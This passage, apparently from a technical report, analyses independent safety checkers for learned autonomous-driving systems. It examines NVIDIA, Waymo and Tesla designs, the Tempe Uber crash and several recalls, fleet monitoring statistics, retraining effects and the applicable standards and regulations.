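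NVIDIA does not explain in its announcement what happens when the two stacks disagree, which determines whether the classical stack limits the network at all. If the classical stack can veto any trajectory, the network can't exceed the classical stack's limits. If a selector scores proposals from both stacks, it can choose the network's plan despite a warning, as happened with the RSS rule in *AutoAgent0*. The classical stack might also act only shortly before a collision, as automatic emergency braking does, and leave other errors to the driver. Under the ASIL decomposition rules, the element that chooses between the stacks would generally have to keep the full ASIL.

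A reviewer would also need to know what the classical stack uses for perception, because "classical" may describe only its planning. NVIDIA says the platform has redundant and diverse sensors but does not say which ones each stack uses.

An older NVIDIA interface, Safety Force Field, is more specific. The *DriveWorks SDK Reference* documents it as a function that expresses safety as constraints on the car's controls, including the steering angle. The code allows up to three constraints at a time. These constraints are close to a static bound in the sense of a rule that engineers can read, but NVIDIA has not linked Safety Force Field to the safety stack in the CLA.

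In its safety report, NVIDIA describes an inspection laboratory for partners whose products run on its platform. The US accreditation body ANAB accredited the laboratory for inspections under ISO 26262, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and several UN regulations. The accreditation means that ANAB considers the laboratory competent to carry out these inspections, not that the end-to-end network, the classical stack or the switch between them has passed one.

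The CLA also received five stars from Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, and NVIDIA attributes part of this score to the car's active safety features. Euro NCAP tests crash protection and a fixed set of dangerous situations. It does not test whether a checker would stop an arbitrary wrong command from the network, so the rating is little evidence for or against the arrangement of the two stacks.

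### Waymo's learned validation layer

Waymo's robotaxis have no human driver, so the company cannot rely on a passenger to correct a gentle drift. In December 2025, Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* described a learned model that generates trajectories and a "separate and rigorous onboard validation layer" that verifies them. Overall, this design matches the doer/checker pattern.

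It is unclear how independent Waymo's validation layer is. Waymo builds its driving software from a large foundation model. One part of this model, the sensor model, combines camera, lidar and radar data. Another predicts the behaviour of other road users, generates trajectories and produces signals for validating them. The smaller network in the car has the same structure. If the validation layer relies on these signals and the sensor model misses a pedestrian, both the planned trajectory and the check may omit that pedestrian. In the classification by Bansal and colleagues, the shared sensor model is upstream of the function that the checker guards, and the checker should not use it.

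Waymo's structure has an advantage over a network that outputs only steering commands, because its model also produces explicit objects, their attributes and a map of the road. Waymo says that these allow it to validate the driving while the car is moving. To check a rule such as "do not enter this cyclist's path", software needs at least a representation of the cyclist and the path.

In August 2026, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* described the layer that checks every trajectory against physical constraints and traffic laws as "AI-based". Waymo calls this layer a hard backstop, but also says it incorporates reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and reasoning inspired by generative AI.

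A safety check can combine a fixed limit with a learned component. Checking a limit on sideways acceleration takes only arithmetic, but a minimum distance from a cyclist also requires a prediction of where the cyclist will be in two seconds. A network can supply that prediction while the required distance stays fixed. If a network instead judges whether the trajectory is acceptable, engineers can no longer read the rule that decides the outcome. Waymo's two accounts do not specify which of these arrangements makes the final decision.

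Only conventional parts of the safety layer can go through the ISO 26262-6 process in the usual way. A machine-learned component that checks driving decisions raises the same problems in that process as a machine-learned driving function, so engineers would have to support it with ISO/PAS 8800 and statistical evidence.

The Littlewood-Rushby bound, *p* × *q*, would not help much either. A large network is almost certain to fail on some input, so a learned checker has a *q* close to 1, and the bound is close to *p*, as if the car had no checker. The real system may be much safer than that, but Waymo would have to show it by measuring how often both parts fail together.

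These objections concern the safety argument under ISO 26262, not whether a learned checker can work. A driverless car needs a checker that can assess traffic situations, and conventional software can do only part of this. Waymo's road record is evidence that its whole system works, but it does not show how much the validation layer contributes. Neither account gives the number of dangerous trajectories that the layer stopped or missed. Without these figures or the code, outsiders cannot tell whether the layer would stop dangerous trajectories from a network that had become worse.

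### The case for end-to-end learning

Waymo uses its validation layer as an argument against competitors. Waymo's vice-president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best AI models hallucinate and that a car cannot refresh its answer as a chatbot can. He reports that pure end-to-end systems did not meet Waymo's safety requirements at its scale of operation. Axios names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies that go further towards end-to-end driving, and notes that strict standards would favour Waymo because of its long head start.

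Tesla argues against fixed rules in *Article 39*, its 2026 submission for European approval of FSD (Supervised), a Level 2 system. Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law provides for new technologies that conflict with existing rules. Tesla argues that its network has learned collision avoidance, safe distances and anticipation from good human driving and continuously optimises the trajectory, and that regulations with fixed rules can therefore prevent it from taking intuitive and safe actions. One requested exemption would allow more sideways acceleration than UN Regulation No. 171, on driver control assistance, permits.

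In an emergency, a checker that always enforced a fixed limit on lateral acceleration could block the better manoeuvre. Suppose a car is travelling at 72 km/h when a child runs into the road 20 metres ahead. Even with immediate braking at 8 m/s², the car needs 25 metres to stop. If it swerves instead, it has one second to move aside. With a limit of 3 m/s², it can move 1.5 metres in that time. Moving 2 metres, which might be enough to miss the child, takes 4 m/s².

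Tesla's evidence for this exemption concerns ordinary driving. Tesla reports that its system produces 55% to 75% fewer events at or above 3 m/s² than people driving Teslas with active safety features, and that the system passed 98.9% of 6,974 roundabout tests without a safety-critical event. These figures are evidence of smooth driving, but they do not measure how often exceeding the limit prevented a collision. If the system rarely reaches 3 m/s², a fixed limit would rarely interfere, so the case for the exemption depends on the few occasions when the limit would interfere.

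Tesla argues more broadly that regulators should judge results instead of compliance with individual rules. Tesla owners drove nearly 2 billion miles with the system in 2025, far more than any simulation study of checkers covers, and those miles included situations that no rule-writer listed in advance. The company reports 40% to 69% fewer major collisions per mile with the system than with manual driving in Teslas that have active safety features, depending on the type of road.

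Tesla acknowledges that the comparison does not account for traffic density, weather, time of day or the complexity of the situation, and that drivers choose when to switch the system on. Tesla's engineers drove about 793,000 miles using the system in eight European countries without a collision that the company attributes to it. By the rule of three, that result is still consistent with a rate as high as one such collision every 264,000 miles.

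A human supervised all of this driving, and Tesla says that people should not judge the system on its manoeuvres alone, because safety also comes from driver monitoring, system limits, warnings and driver education. The collision rates therefore measure the car and the driver together, and do not show how many of the network's errors the driver corrected. Engineers would need that number for an error budget.

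Comma.ai's experience also supports the case for learning. Its hand-written optimiser needed careful tuning, and its driving networks learned to exploit flaws in the hand-coded simulator. Comma.ai expects a learned simulator to improve with more data and computing power. Waymo likewise prefers data to "brittle human priors" in its own driving model. These are reasons to replace hand-written driving software, but not to remove hand-written limits on a driving model's output. Comma.ai kept the panda's limits when it removed the optimiser.

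Tesla's objection is strongest against a limit that is the same in every situation. A checker could allow 3 m/s² in normal driving and 5 m/s² when an obstacle is too close for braking and the space beside it is free. Engineers could fix both values and the rule for switching between them before release. But the checker would have to detect the obstacle and the free space reliably, and a wrong detection could permit the violent swerve that the lower limit was meant to prevent.

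## What crash investigations and recalls show

Crash investigators can examine recorded data that manufacturers rarely publish, including what a car's fixed limits did in the last seconds before impact. In the best-documented case, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian after its limits had restricted hard braking. Recall filings are much shorter and contain the manufacturer's account of a defect, but usually not whether the car had independent safety software.

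### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber had converted into an automated test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), found that the car was driving itself at about 72 km/h on a dry, lit road. The operator behind the wheel was supposed to take over in an emergency, but she was streaming a television show on her phone.

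The radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres away. The software never classified her as a pedestrian:

| Time before impact | Speed | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 71 km/h | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | 72 km/h | Other | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 4.2 s | 72 km/h | Vehicle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
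| 3.9 s | 72 km/h | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | 72 km/h | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 s | 72 km/h | Bicycle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 2.5 s | 72 km/h | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 s | 70 km/h | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | 70 km/h | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

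Each time the software reclassified the object, it discarded the record of the object's earlier positions, so it could not detect the steady sideways movement. When a class lasted long enough for a new record to build up, the software predicted the object's path from that record and a typical goal for the class. For vehicles and bicycles, the goal was to follow their lane. The software treated objects classed as "other" as stationary. Its goals for pedestrians did not include crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect people to do this.

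At 1.5 seconds, the software planned to steer around the object to the right. By 1.2 seconds, that manoeuvre was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency.

### One second without braking

Uber had set fixed limits on automatic braking of 7 m/s² for deceleration and 5 m/s³ for jerk. If avoiding a collision required exceeding either limit, the software held back braking for one second, a delay Uber called "action suppression", while it verified the hazard and looked for another path. Uber expected the operator to take over, but the software gave no warning. Uber told investigators it had added the delay because false alarms could cause extreme manoeuvres.

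After the delay, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 63 km/h, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

This rule produced the weakest response in the most urgent situations. The car could brake at once if avoiding a collision required a deceleration of 6.9 m/s² and the jerk limit allowed it, but if 7.1 m/s² was required, the car waited a second, after which the braking it needed was usually even further beyond the limit. A checker that reduces an excessive braking command to the limit would have kept most of the braking.

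A rough calculation shows how much each part of the design mattered. From the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when it recognised the emergency, and it was already slowing at about 1 m/s² for a planned turn. Police tests found that it could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road. If braking had started immediately, the approximate impact speeds would have been:

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Impact speed |
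|---|---|
| As recorded, with the delay | 63 km/h |
| Up to 7 m/s², jerk of 5 m/s³ | 50 km/h |
| Up to 7 m/s², jerk of 20 m/s³ | 35 km/h |
| Up to 9 m/s², jerk of 20 m/s³ | 20 km/h |

The jerk limit mattered about as much as the delay, because braking takes more than a second to build up at 5 m/s³. In the last row, the car also arrives about half a second later. A person walking at 1.4 m/s covers another 0.7 metres in that time and may be out of the car's path.

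The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing an action can be reasonable in a system under development, where false alarms are expected. It criticised the decision not to brake when a crash was unavoidable, because braking would still have reduced the impact speed. It found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. The contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of operators. An attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to respond. Uber had stopped using a second operator in each car about five months before the crash.

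Uber had some reason to worry about sudden braking. In the 18 months before the crash, its test cars were in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB report does not link these crashes to false alarms, and drivers also run into the back of cars that brake correctly.

After the crash, Uber removed the delay, raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³ and let the car brake to soften an unavoidable impact. Uber reported no increase in false hard braking. But it was then testing at no more than 40 km/h on a one-mile loop, so this result does not show that the delay was unnecessary at 72 km/h.

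### The checker that Uber switched off

The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking was a kind of independent checker. It could detect pedestrians and cyclists with its own radar and camera, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber said this was because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the brake module could not choose between conflicting commands. ISO 26262 requires engineers to resolve such problems of interference and switching between channels before they can rely on redundancy. After the crash, Uber resolved both by changing its radar frequency and agreeing with Volvo on which command takes priority.

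Volvo simulated how its system would have responded, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's speed and angle. Emergency braking started 1.4 seconds before the original impact. In 17 variations, it slowed the car enough for the pedestrian to walk clear. In the other three, it cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h.

The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and the car's speed was close to the 69 km/h limit of Volvo's pedestrian function. Physical testing partly addresses these uncertainties. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, repeated the scene on a closed course at the same speed, using a standard XC90 and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it.

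A simpler checker might also have worked, because Uber's sensors had detected something in the road for more than five seconds. A rule that brakes for any object in the car's lane, whatever its class, would have triggered 1.5 seconds before impact, when the car was about 28 metres away. If braking had built up to 9 m/s² at 20 m/s³, the car would have stopped in about 25 metres. The remaining 3 metres would have allowed the checker a delay of about 0.15 seconds. A rule based on the object's measured sideways movement could have acted earlier if it kept the object's history when the class changed.

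### Ford's limit for stationary objects

Seven years after the Tempe crash, NHTSA described a similar trade-off in production cars. It found that Ford had designed its adaptive cruise control to ignore stationary objects when the car approaches at 62 mph (100 km/h) or more, because the sensors can falsely detect such objects at long distances. Comfortable braking at 4 m/s² from 100 km/h takes 96 metres, so it depends on distant detections, which are the least reliable.

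NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes in which Ford Mustang Mach-Es hit stationary vehicles. The cars were using BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. The crashes killed one person in San Antonio in February 2024 and two in Philadelphia a week later. Collision Repair Mag reports that investigators found that neither the driver nor the system braked or steered just before either impact.

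Ford's speed threshold could explain why the cruise control did not brake, but this is an inference. The NTSB attributed the Philadelphia crash to the driver, who was impaired by alcohol, probably distracted by a phone, and too reliant on the system. It also criticised Ford for letting the car travel about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone. According to AutoGuide's *Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes Caused By System's Glaring Limitations*, the investigators found that the latest versions of BlueCruise would not have prevented the crashes. They were also concerned that drivers could switch off automatic emergency braking.

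Like Uber's delay, Ford's threshold removes the response instead of weakening it. A milder rule could warn the driver and slow the car at 1.5 m/s² until the sensors confirm or dismiss the object. If the detection proved false after two seconds, the car would have lost about 11 km/h. That is a nuisance on a motorway, and it would become a hazard if false detections were frequent. But two seconds of warning would also give the driver most of the time needed to react.

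### Injuries from unnecessary braking

In April 2024, two motorcyclists rear-ended test cars operated by Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, within five days of each other. In Las Vegas, a Zoox car braked for a cyclist beside it while a motorcyclist behind was accelerating, apparently to overtake. In San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes quickly approached a Zoox car from behind and crossed from its left side to its right. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked. Zoox describes the braking as unnecessarily hard in both cases.

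NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) concluded that hard braking by Zoox's software had contributed to four collisions, three of which caused injuries. Each involved a vulnerable road user, a category that includes motorcyclists. On 13 March 2025, Zoox filed a recall of the software in 258 vehicles. According to the filing, the software may have braked hard because it reacted too cautiously or wrongly anticipated a collision. The remedy was new software, which Zoox had finished installing by 7 November 2024.

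Zoox told NHTSA that, in its preliminary view, neither problem was a defect, because such situations were rare and the harm was minor. It reported no recurrence after 28 April 2024. NHTSA accepted the evidence that the update had worked, but pointed out that unnecessary braking raises the risk of a rear-end crash.

Neither document describes a checker, so the effect of one can only be inferred. A cap on braking would have given the motorcyclists more room. If a car brakes at 8 m/s² and the rider behind takes one second to react, the gap shrinks by 4 metres in that second and the rider ends up closing at 29 km/h. Braking at 4 m/s² halves both figures. The same cap would also have weakened the braking that the pedestrian in Tempe needed.

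A checker could avoid this conflict by permitting hard braking only if it detects an obstacle ahead. That might have prevented the San Francisco crash, since braking does not help against a vehicle approaching from behind. The Las Vegas case is harder because a checker would have to predict whether a cyclist was about to enter the car's path. NHTSA's recall notice mentions cyclists entering a nearby crosswalk.

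### Passing a stopped school bus

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's robotaxis stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on too early. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed on 10 December, covers 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

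Waymo's software is designed to wait for school buses, but also to avoid obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. According to the recall filing, these two correct requirements came into conflict after a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. While waiting, the software could then determine that its vehicle was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle and should move. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo installed an update that prevents the requirement to avoid obstruction from overriding the requirement to wait.

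No limit on acceleration, steering or following distance would have prevented this error. In the first known event, on 22 September, the car slowed to 8 km/h and then drove past the bus. It could pass gently, with a clear path ahead, and still be in the wrong place if a child stepped out. This is therefore the same kind of error as the slow drift in the running example.

A fixed rule could still prohibit the car from passing a school bus while its red lights are flashing or its stop arm is extended. Engineers can write this rule completely, and it would not change when they retrain the prediction model. But the checker would have to recognise the lights and the arm, which conventional software cannot do reliably. The rule would also have to take priority over everything except an imminent collision. Waymo says that its validation layer checks trajectories against traffic laws. The filing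 does not mention that layer, so it is unclear whether the layer lacked the rule, misread the scene or relied on the same faulty prediction.

The remedy may not have been enough. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update was complete. It has not yet established why.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles and describes 13 cases in April and May 2026 in which a vehicle entered a closed or active freeway construction zone. According to the filing, the software gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. In June, Waymo installed software that recognises these zones better, gives them higher priority and slows the car when it may be in one.

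Further incidents followed. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that California barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways nationwide and filed another recall, for which it is still developing a remedy.

Keeping the cars off freeways is also a fixed limit, but it restricts the operational design domain instead of commands. The car can enforce it with a map and its own position, without having to recognise traffic cones. Waymo used the same approach after an empty robotaxi detected floodwater on a 40 mph road in April 2026, slowed down, but still drove in. The interim remedy in Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 vehicles, is to keep cars away from faster roads when and where flooding is likely. Such limits work even when perception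 fails, but they also prevent journeys that would have been safe.

### From cases to rates

A single well-documented crash can prove that a failure mode exists. After the Tempe crash, engineers cannot assume that a limit on braking is harmless just because it only makes the car brake more gently. But one crash cannot establish how often such a limit blocks necessary braking. Uber's cars had driven that test route about 50,000 times, but one death in 50,000 trips is not a fair estimate of the risk, because the route was singled out only after the crash.

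Even a simple count, such as the number of school bus citations, can be uncertain. School Transportation News' *NHTSA Investigates Autonomous Waymo Rides After Illegal School Bus Passing* reports that Waymo drives about 2 million miles a week. The 12 citations span about seven weeks, so the rate is roughly one per 1.2 million miles. The true rate of violations must be higher, because a citation requires a camera or a police officer, and Waymo's first known event did not lead to one. NHTSA considered it highly likely that similar incidents had gone unreported. A risk estimate would also need the number of times the cars met a stopped school bus, which the recall filing does not give.

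These records don't include crashes that a checker prevented. If Volvo's system had stopped the car in Tempe, there would have been no investigation, and probably no public trace of the error in Uber's software. Volvo's result of 17 avoided collisions out of 20 comes from varying one real crash, so it cannot be used as a success rate for other crashes. To count prevented crashes, a manufacturer would have to record every intervention and work out what the car would have done without it.

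## Monitoring after release

Engineers set a static bound before release, using assumptions about how hard other cars brake, how accurately sensors measure and how often the network fails. Once customers are driving the car, the manufacturer can compare these assumptions with far more traffic than any test programme covers. To do this, it also has to record what the checker does.

The onboard checker tests each command within milliseconds and can prevent the crash that command would cause, whereas fleet monitoring collects data from many cars over days or months and can only prevent later crashes. But fleet monitoring can also reveal errors that the checker misses because they break no limit. For example, a count of unintended lane crossings across the fleet can reveal slow drift.

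### From an intervention to a new release

When the checker blocks a command, such as a sharp turn at a line of fresh tar, the car stores the rejected command, the limit, the command it carried out instead, its speed, the software version and several seconds of sensor data from before and after the event. It also logs near approaches to a limit, such as steering commands above 90% of the permitted value. These are more common than interventions, so engineers can use them to detect a change sooner. If the network produces 50 near approaches for every intervention and both rise by the same proportion, engineers can detect the rise in about a fiftieth of the driving distance they would need using interventions alone.

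Engineers sort true interventions from false ones, partly by replaying the scenes in a simulator with the checker switched off. Some cases need human judgement, and reviewing a random sample keeps the work manageable. If reviewers find 30 false interventions in a sample of 100, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all interventions that are false is 21% to 40%.

Human review becomes difficult as a fleet grows. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read reports of incidents with highly automated cars for *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers. They judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police. Two of the three authors had to agree, and all three discussed the remaining cases. They call the method unsustainable as incidents increase. A manufacturer with thousands of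 interventions a month would have to automate most of the sorting and check the results against a sample that people have reviewed.

Next, engineers compare the rates with the safety case, which is the structured argument, with its evidence, that the car is safe in its operational design domain (ODD). If a rate is higher than the safety case allows, they look for the cause by grouping events by place, weather and software version. If 40 of 60 interventions in a month come from one resurfaced stretch of motorway, the new surface is the likely cause. Engineers can respond in three ways:

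| Change | In the tar example | Work before release |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Retrain it with images of resurfaced roads | Test the new network |
| Limit | Allow the steering angle to change less quickly | Verify the checker again under Part 6 and measure false interventions |
| ODD | Disable the function on that stretch | Test that the map and the car's position enforce the restriction |

Restricting the ODD is often the quickest option because the network and the limits stay the same. Stillman reports in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* that Waymo did this when it suspended freeway driving.

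A limit that changes between releases is still static, because the car does not adjust it while driving. If new software goes to a small part of the fleet first, an unexpected rise in interventions affects only those cars.

### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires safety performance indicators because a manufacturer can collect large amounts of data without learning whether its safety case is still correct. Under the standard's definition, given in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024), an indicator is a measured quantity, backed by evidence, that engineers compare with a threshold to test a claim in the safety case. A monthly count of interventions is not an indicator by itself, because it has no threshold and supports no claim. If an indicator crosses its threshold, the claim is false as stated,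 even if nobody was hurt.

Three indicators suit a car with a checker. The thresholds here are only illustrative:

| Metric | Claim in the safety case | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions per 1,000 km | The network rarely proposes a command that breaks a limit | 0.1 |
| Share of hard stops in which the car ahead brakes harder than 8 m/s² | The safe distance allows for nearly all braking by other drivers | 1 in 10,000 |
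| Share of the checker's confirmed obstacles that the network missed | The network's miss rate fits the error budget | 1 in 1,000 |

ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) gives two examples of how engineers can set thresholds. They might derive a tolerable rate of one accident per X kilometres from traffic statistics, or compare an unwanted steering intervention with a gust of side wind, which drivers already cope with.

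The braking indicator directly tests an assumption of the safe-distance formula, without requiring a dangerous situation. If a car brakes at 10 m/s², a car 100 metres behind it is in little danger, but the measurement is still evidence against an assumed maximum of 8 m/s². Cars can collect this data even while a person is driving.

Measuring another car's braking is harder than measuring its speed. If each speed reading can be wrong by up to 0.2 m/s, two readings 0.1 seconds apart can give a deceleration wrong by 4 m/s², enough to make ordinary braking look like a violation. Readings one second apart reduce the error to 0.4 m/s² but can miss a short peak in braking.

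The obstacle indicator compares the checker's detections with the network's, so it works only if the checker has its own perception. Engineers first have to remove the checker's false detections, such as spray or exhaust. They can then estimate how many obstacles both systems missed. Suppose both detected 98,900 obstacles, only the checker detected another 1,000, and only the network detected another 100. Among the obstacles that the network detected, the checker missed 100 for every 98,900 it found. If the same ratio holds for those that the network missed, the number missed by both is

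1,000 × 100/98,900 ≈ 1.

This calculation assumes that the two systems miss obstacles independently, so a common cause such as fog could make the true number much higher. A log of disagreements does not contain obstacles that both systems miss, so engineers have to look for them in crash reports, complaints and tests with a third sensor.

### When interventions become rarer

Fewer interventions can mean that the network has improved or that the checker no longer recognises dangerous commands. In the following example, both changes halve the number of interventions:

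| Per 10,000 km | Before | Better network | Blind checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands from the network | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Share that the checker blocks | 99.9% | 99.9% | 50% |
| Interventions | About 2 | About 1 | 1 |
| Dangerous commands that reach the actuators | 0.002 | 0.001 | 1 |

With the blind checker, 500 times as many dangerous commands reach the steering and brakes as before, yet the lower intervention count looks like an improvement. A dirty lidar, a misaligned radar or an incorrect limit entered during an update could make the checker miss these commands.

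To tell the two cases apart, engineers need measurements that do not depend on the network's mistakes. At each start, the car can send the checker a set of commands that it must reject and that the actuators do not carry out. This test reveals a wrong limit but not a dirty sensor. To detect a dirty sensor, engineers can track how many objects the checker detects per kilometre on comparable roads. A better network does not change that number, so a sudden fall suggests a fault in the checker.

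Easier driving can also reduce interventions. If a fleet has 4 interventions per 10,000 km in cities and 1 per 10,000 km on motorways, its average is 2.5 when it drives half its distance on each type of road. If the motorway share rises to 80%, the average falls to 1.6, although neither the network nor the checker has changed. Engineers should therefore compare rates for the same type of road, and preferably for the same weather and time of day.

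### How many kilometres reveal a doubled rate

An increase can also be chance. Suppose the rate was 1 intervention per 10,000 km and engineers suspect that it has doubled to 2. If interventions occur independently at a constant rate, the probability of exactly *k* interventions follows the Poisson distribution,

P(k) = e^(−μ) μᵏ/k!,

where *μ* is the expected number. The calculation for 100,000 km has three steps:

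1. The old rate predicts 10 interventions and the doubled rate predicts 20.
2. Engineers choose the lowest alarm count that the old rate would reach less than 5% of the time. At the old rate, the chance of 15 or more interventions is 8.3%, which is too high. The chance of 16 or more is 4.9%, so they set the alarm at 16.
3. If the rate has really doubled, the chance of reaching 16 or more is 84%.

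The same calculation for other distances gives:

| Distance | Expected at old and doubled rate | Alarm at | False alarm | Doubling detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 km | 2 and 4 | 6 | 1.7% | 21% |
| 50,000 km | 5 and 10 | 10 | 3.2% | 54% |
| 100,000 km | 10 and 20 | 16 | 4.9% | 84% |
| 200,000 km | 20 and 40 | 29 | 3.4% | 97% |

For an 80% chance of detection, the fleet must drive about 91,000 km. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 50 km a day covers 100,000 km in two days, whereas a single test car would take more than five years. The required distance grows in proportion to the rarity of the event. If the old rate were one hazardous event in 10 million km, the same fleet would need more than five years to detect a doubling with the same confidence. Frequent warning signs, such as interventions and near approaches, are therefore much more useful than crashes for fast monitoring.

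The calculation treats the old rate as known. If engineers have to estimate it, they need about 200,000 km with each software version for a similar chance of detection. They can exclude the effect of season by running both versions at the same time in randomly chosen halves of the fleet.

Interventions also come in clusters. If 16 cars pass the same badly marked roadworks and the checker in each car intervenes, the 16 interventions reflect one problem, and the Poisson calculation overstates the evidence for a general change. Engineers can count each site once or analyse such clusters separately.

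Monitoring more indicators causes more false alarms. With 20 independent indicators and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm in each round of checks is 64%. Lowering the rate to 0.25% per indicator reduces that chance to about 5%, but the fleet then has to drive farther before a real change can be detected.

### Retraining behind an unchanged checker

When engineers retrain the network, they do not have to repeat all the safety work. Much of the evidence for the checker remains valid, but the evidence for how the two work together may not:

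| Evidence | After the network changes |
|---|---|
| Proofs and tests that the checker enforces its limits | Valid if its code, limits and hardware are unchanged |
| Memory separation | Valid if the hardware still enforces it |
| Timing | Needs new measurements, since a larger network can delay access to shared memory |
| Braking of other cars | Mostly valid, but other drivers may react differently if the car merges or follows more closely |
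| The network's rate of dangerous outputs | No longer valid |
| The share of those outputs that the checker misses | No longer valid, since the new network may make different errors |
| The rate of false interventions | No longer valid |

Retraining the network can change the checker's miss rate, and engineers can easily overlook this because the checker has not changed. Suppose the old network produces 1,000 dangerous outputs over some distance: 999 sudden swerves and one slow drift. The checker stops the swerves and misses the drift. Over the same distance, the retrained network produces 100 dangerous outputs, but ten of them are slow drifts. The network now produces 90% fewer dangerous outputs, but ten times as many get past the checker.

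Retraining changes the network's failure rate, *p* in the Littlewood-Rushby bound *p* × *q*, but normally doesn't change *q*, the probability that the checker is imperfect. This favours a checker that meets its safety requirement by itself. If the safety case instead depends on the checker's measured miss rate, engineers have to measure that rate again for each new network.

Customer cars can help test a new network in "shadow mode", in which the network calculates commands from live sensor data but the car does not carry them out. A thousand cars that each drive an hour a day need 30 days to complete the 30,000 hours that the rule of three requires for a rate of 10⁻⁴ dangerous outputs per hour. If the manufacturer retrains the network every month, that test lasts until the next retraining.

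Shadow mode also leaves out the effects of the network's own errors. If the network outputs a command to steer slightly to the left, the real car stays in the middle of the lane and the next camera image shows it centred, so small errors never build up into a lane departure. Before releasing the network to a few cars, engineers therefore also need to test it in a simulator or on a test track, where its commands change the next camera image.

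### Duties under standards and law

The standards set out a process for monitoring, while the laws mainly concern what manufacturers must report to authorities. Their status in December 2026 is as follows:

| Document | Status | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Published standard | Observing the function in use and resolving issues |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published specification, due for replacement | Field data, field risk and retraining |
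| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force | Approval of fully automated vehicles, including reporting in service |
| UN regulation on automated driving systems | Not yet in force | Approval, monitoring and reporting |
| US Standing General Order | In force | Crash reports |

The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 extended the standard to the period after customers start using a function. Its clause 13 covers the topics that manufacturers should observe and a process for evaluating and resolving issues. Clause 14 of ISO/PAS 8800 is more specific to learned components and covers field data collection, evaluation of field risk, countermeasures and periodic re-evaluation of the safety argument. A separate part covers retraining, revalidation, reapproval and redeployment, so a network's approval does not automatically extend to its retrained version. Both documents are voluntary unless a law or contract requires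 them.

In the European Union, Regulation 2022/1426 sets the approval procedure for fully automated vehicles and requires manufacturers to report on their safety in service.

The planned UN regulation has a wider scope, but it cannot enter into force before late January 2027. The treaty parties received the draft on 30 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026). They have six months to object, and the regulation takes effect at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of them do.

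GRVA's draft relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on fixed pass-or-fail tests. Manufacturers would have to monitor performance continuously (UN News, 2026) and report "critical and significant occurrences" (Connected Automated Driving). Vehicles would have to record safety-relevant data. A companion document proposes similar monitoring as a global technical regulation (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026).

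The choice of indicators matters in this approach. If a manufacturer reports only crashes, authorities may learn too late that its checker has become less effective.

The United States has required crash reports since 2021. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs for three years from its issue in April 2025. It applies to named companies and to crashes on public roads in which the automation was active at any time during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it.

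Companies must report a crash within five days if it kills someone, sends someone to hospital, triggers an airbag or involves a collision with a vulnerable road user. For systems at Level 3 and above, the same deadline applies if a vehicle has to be towed away. Companies must include less serious crashes of these systems in monthly reports if the expected damage exceeds $1,000, or if the automated car was the only vehicle involved or struck something.

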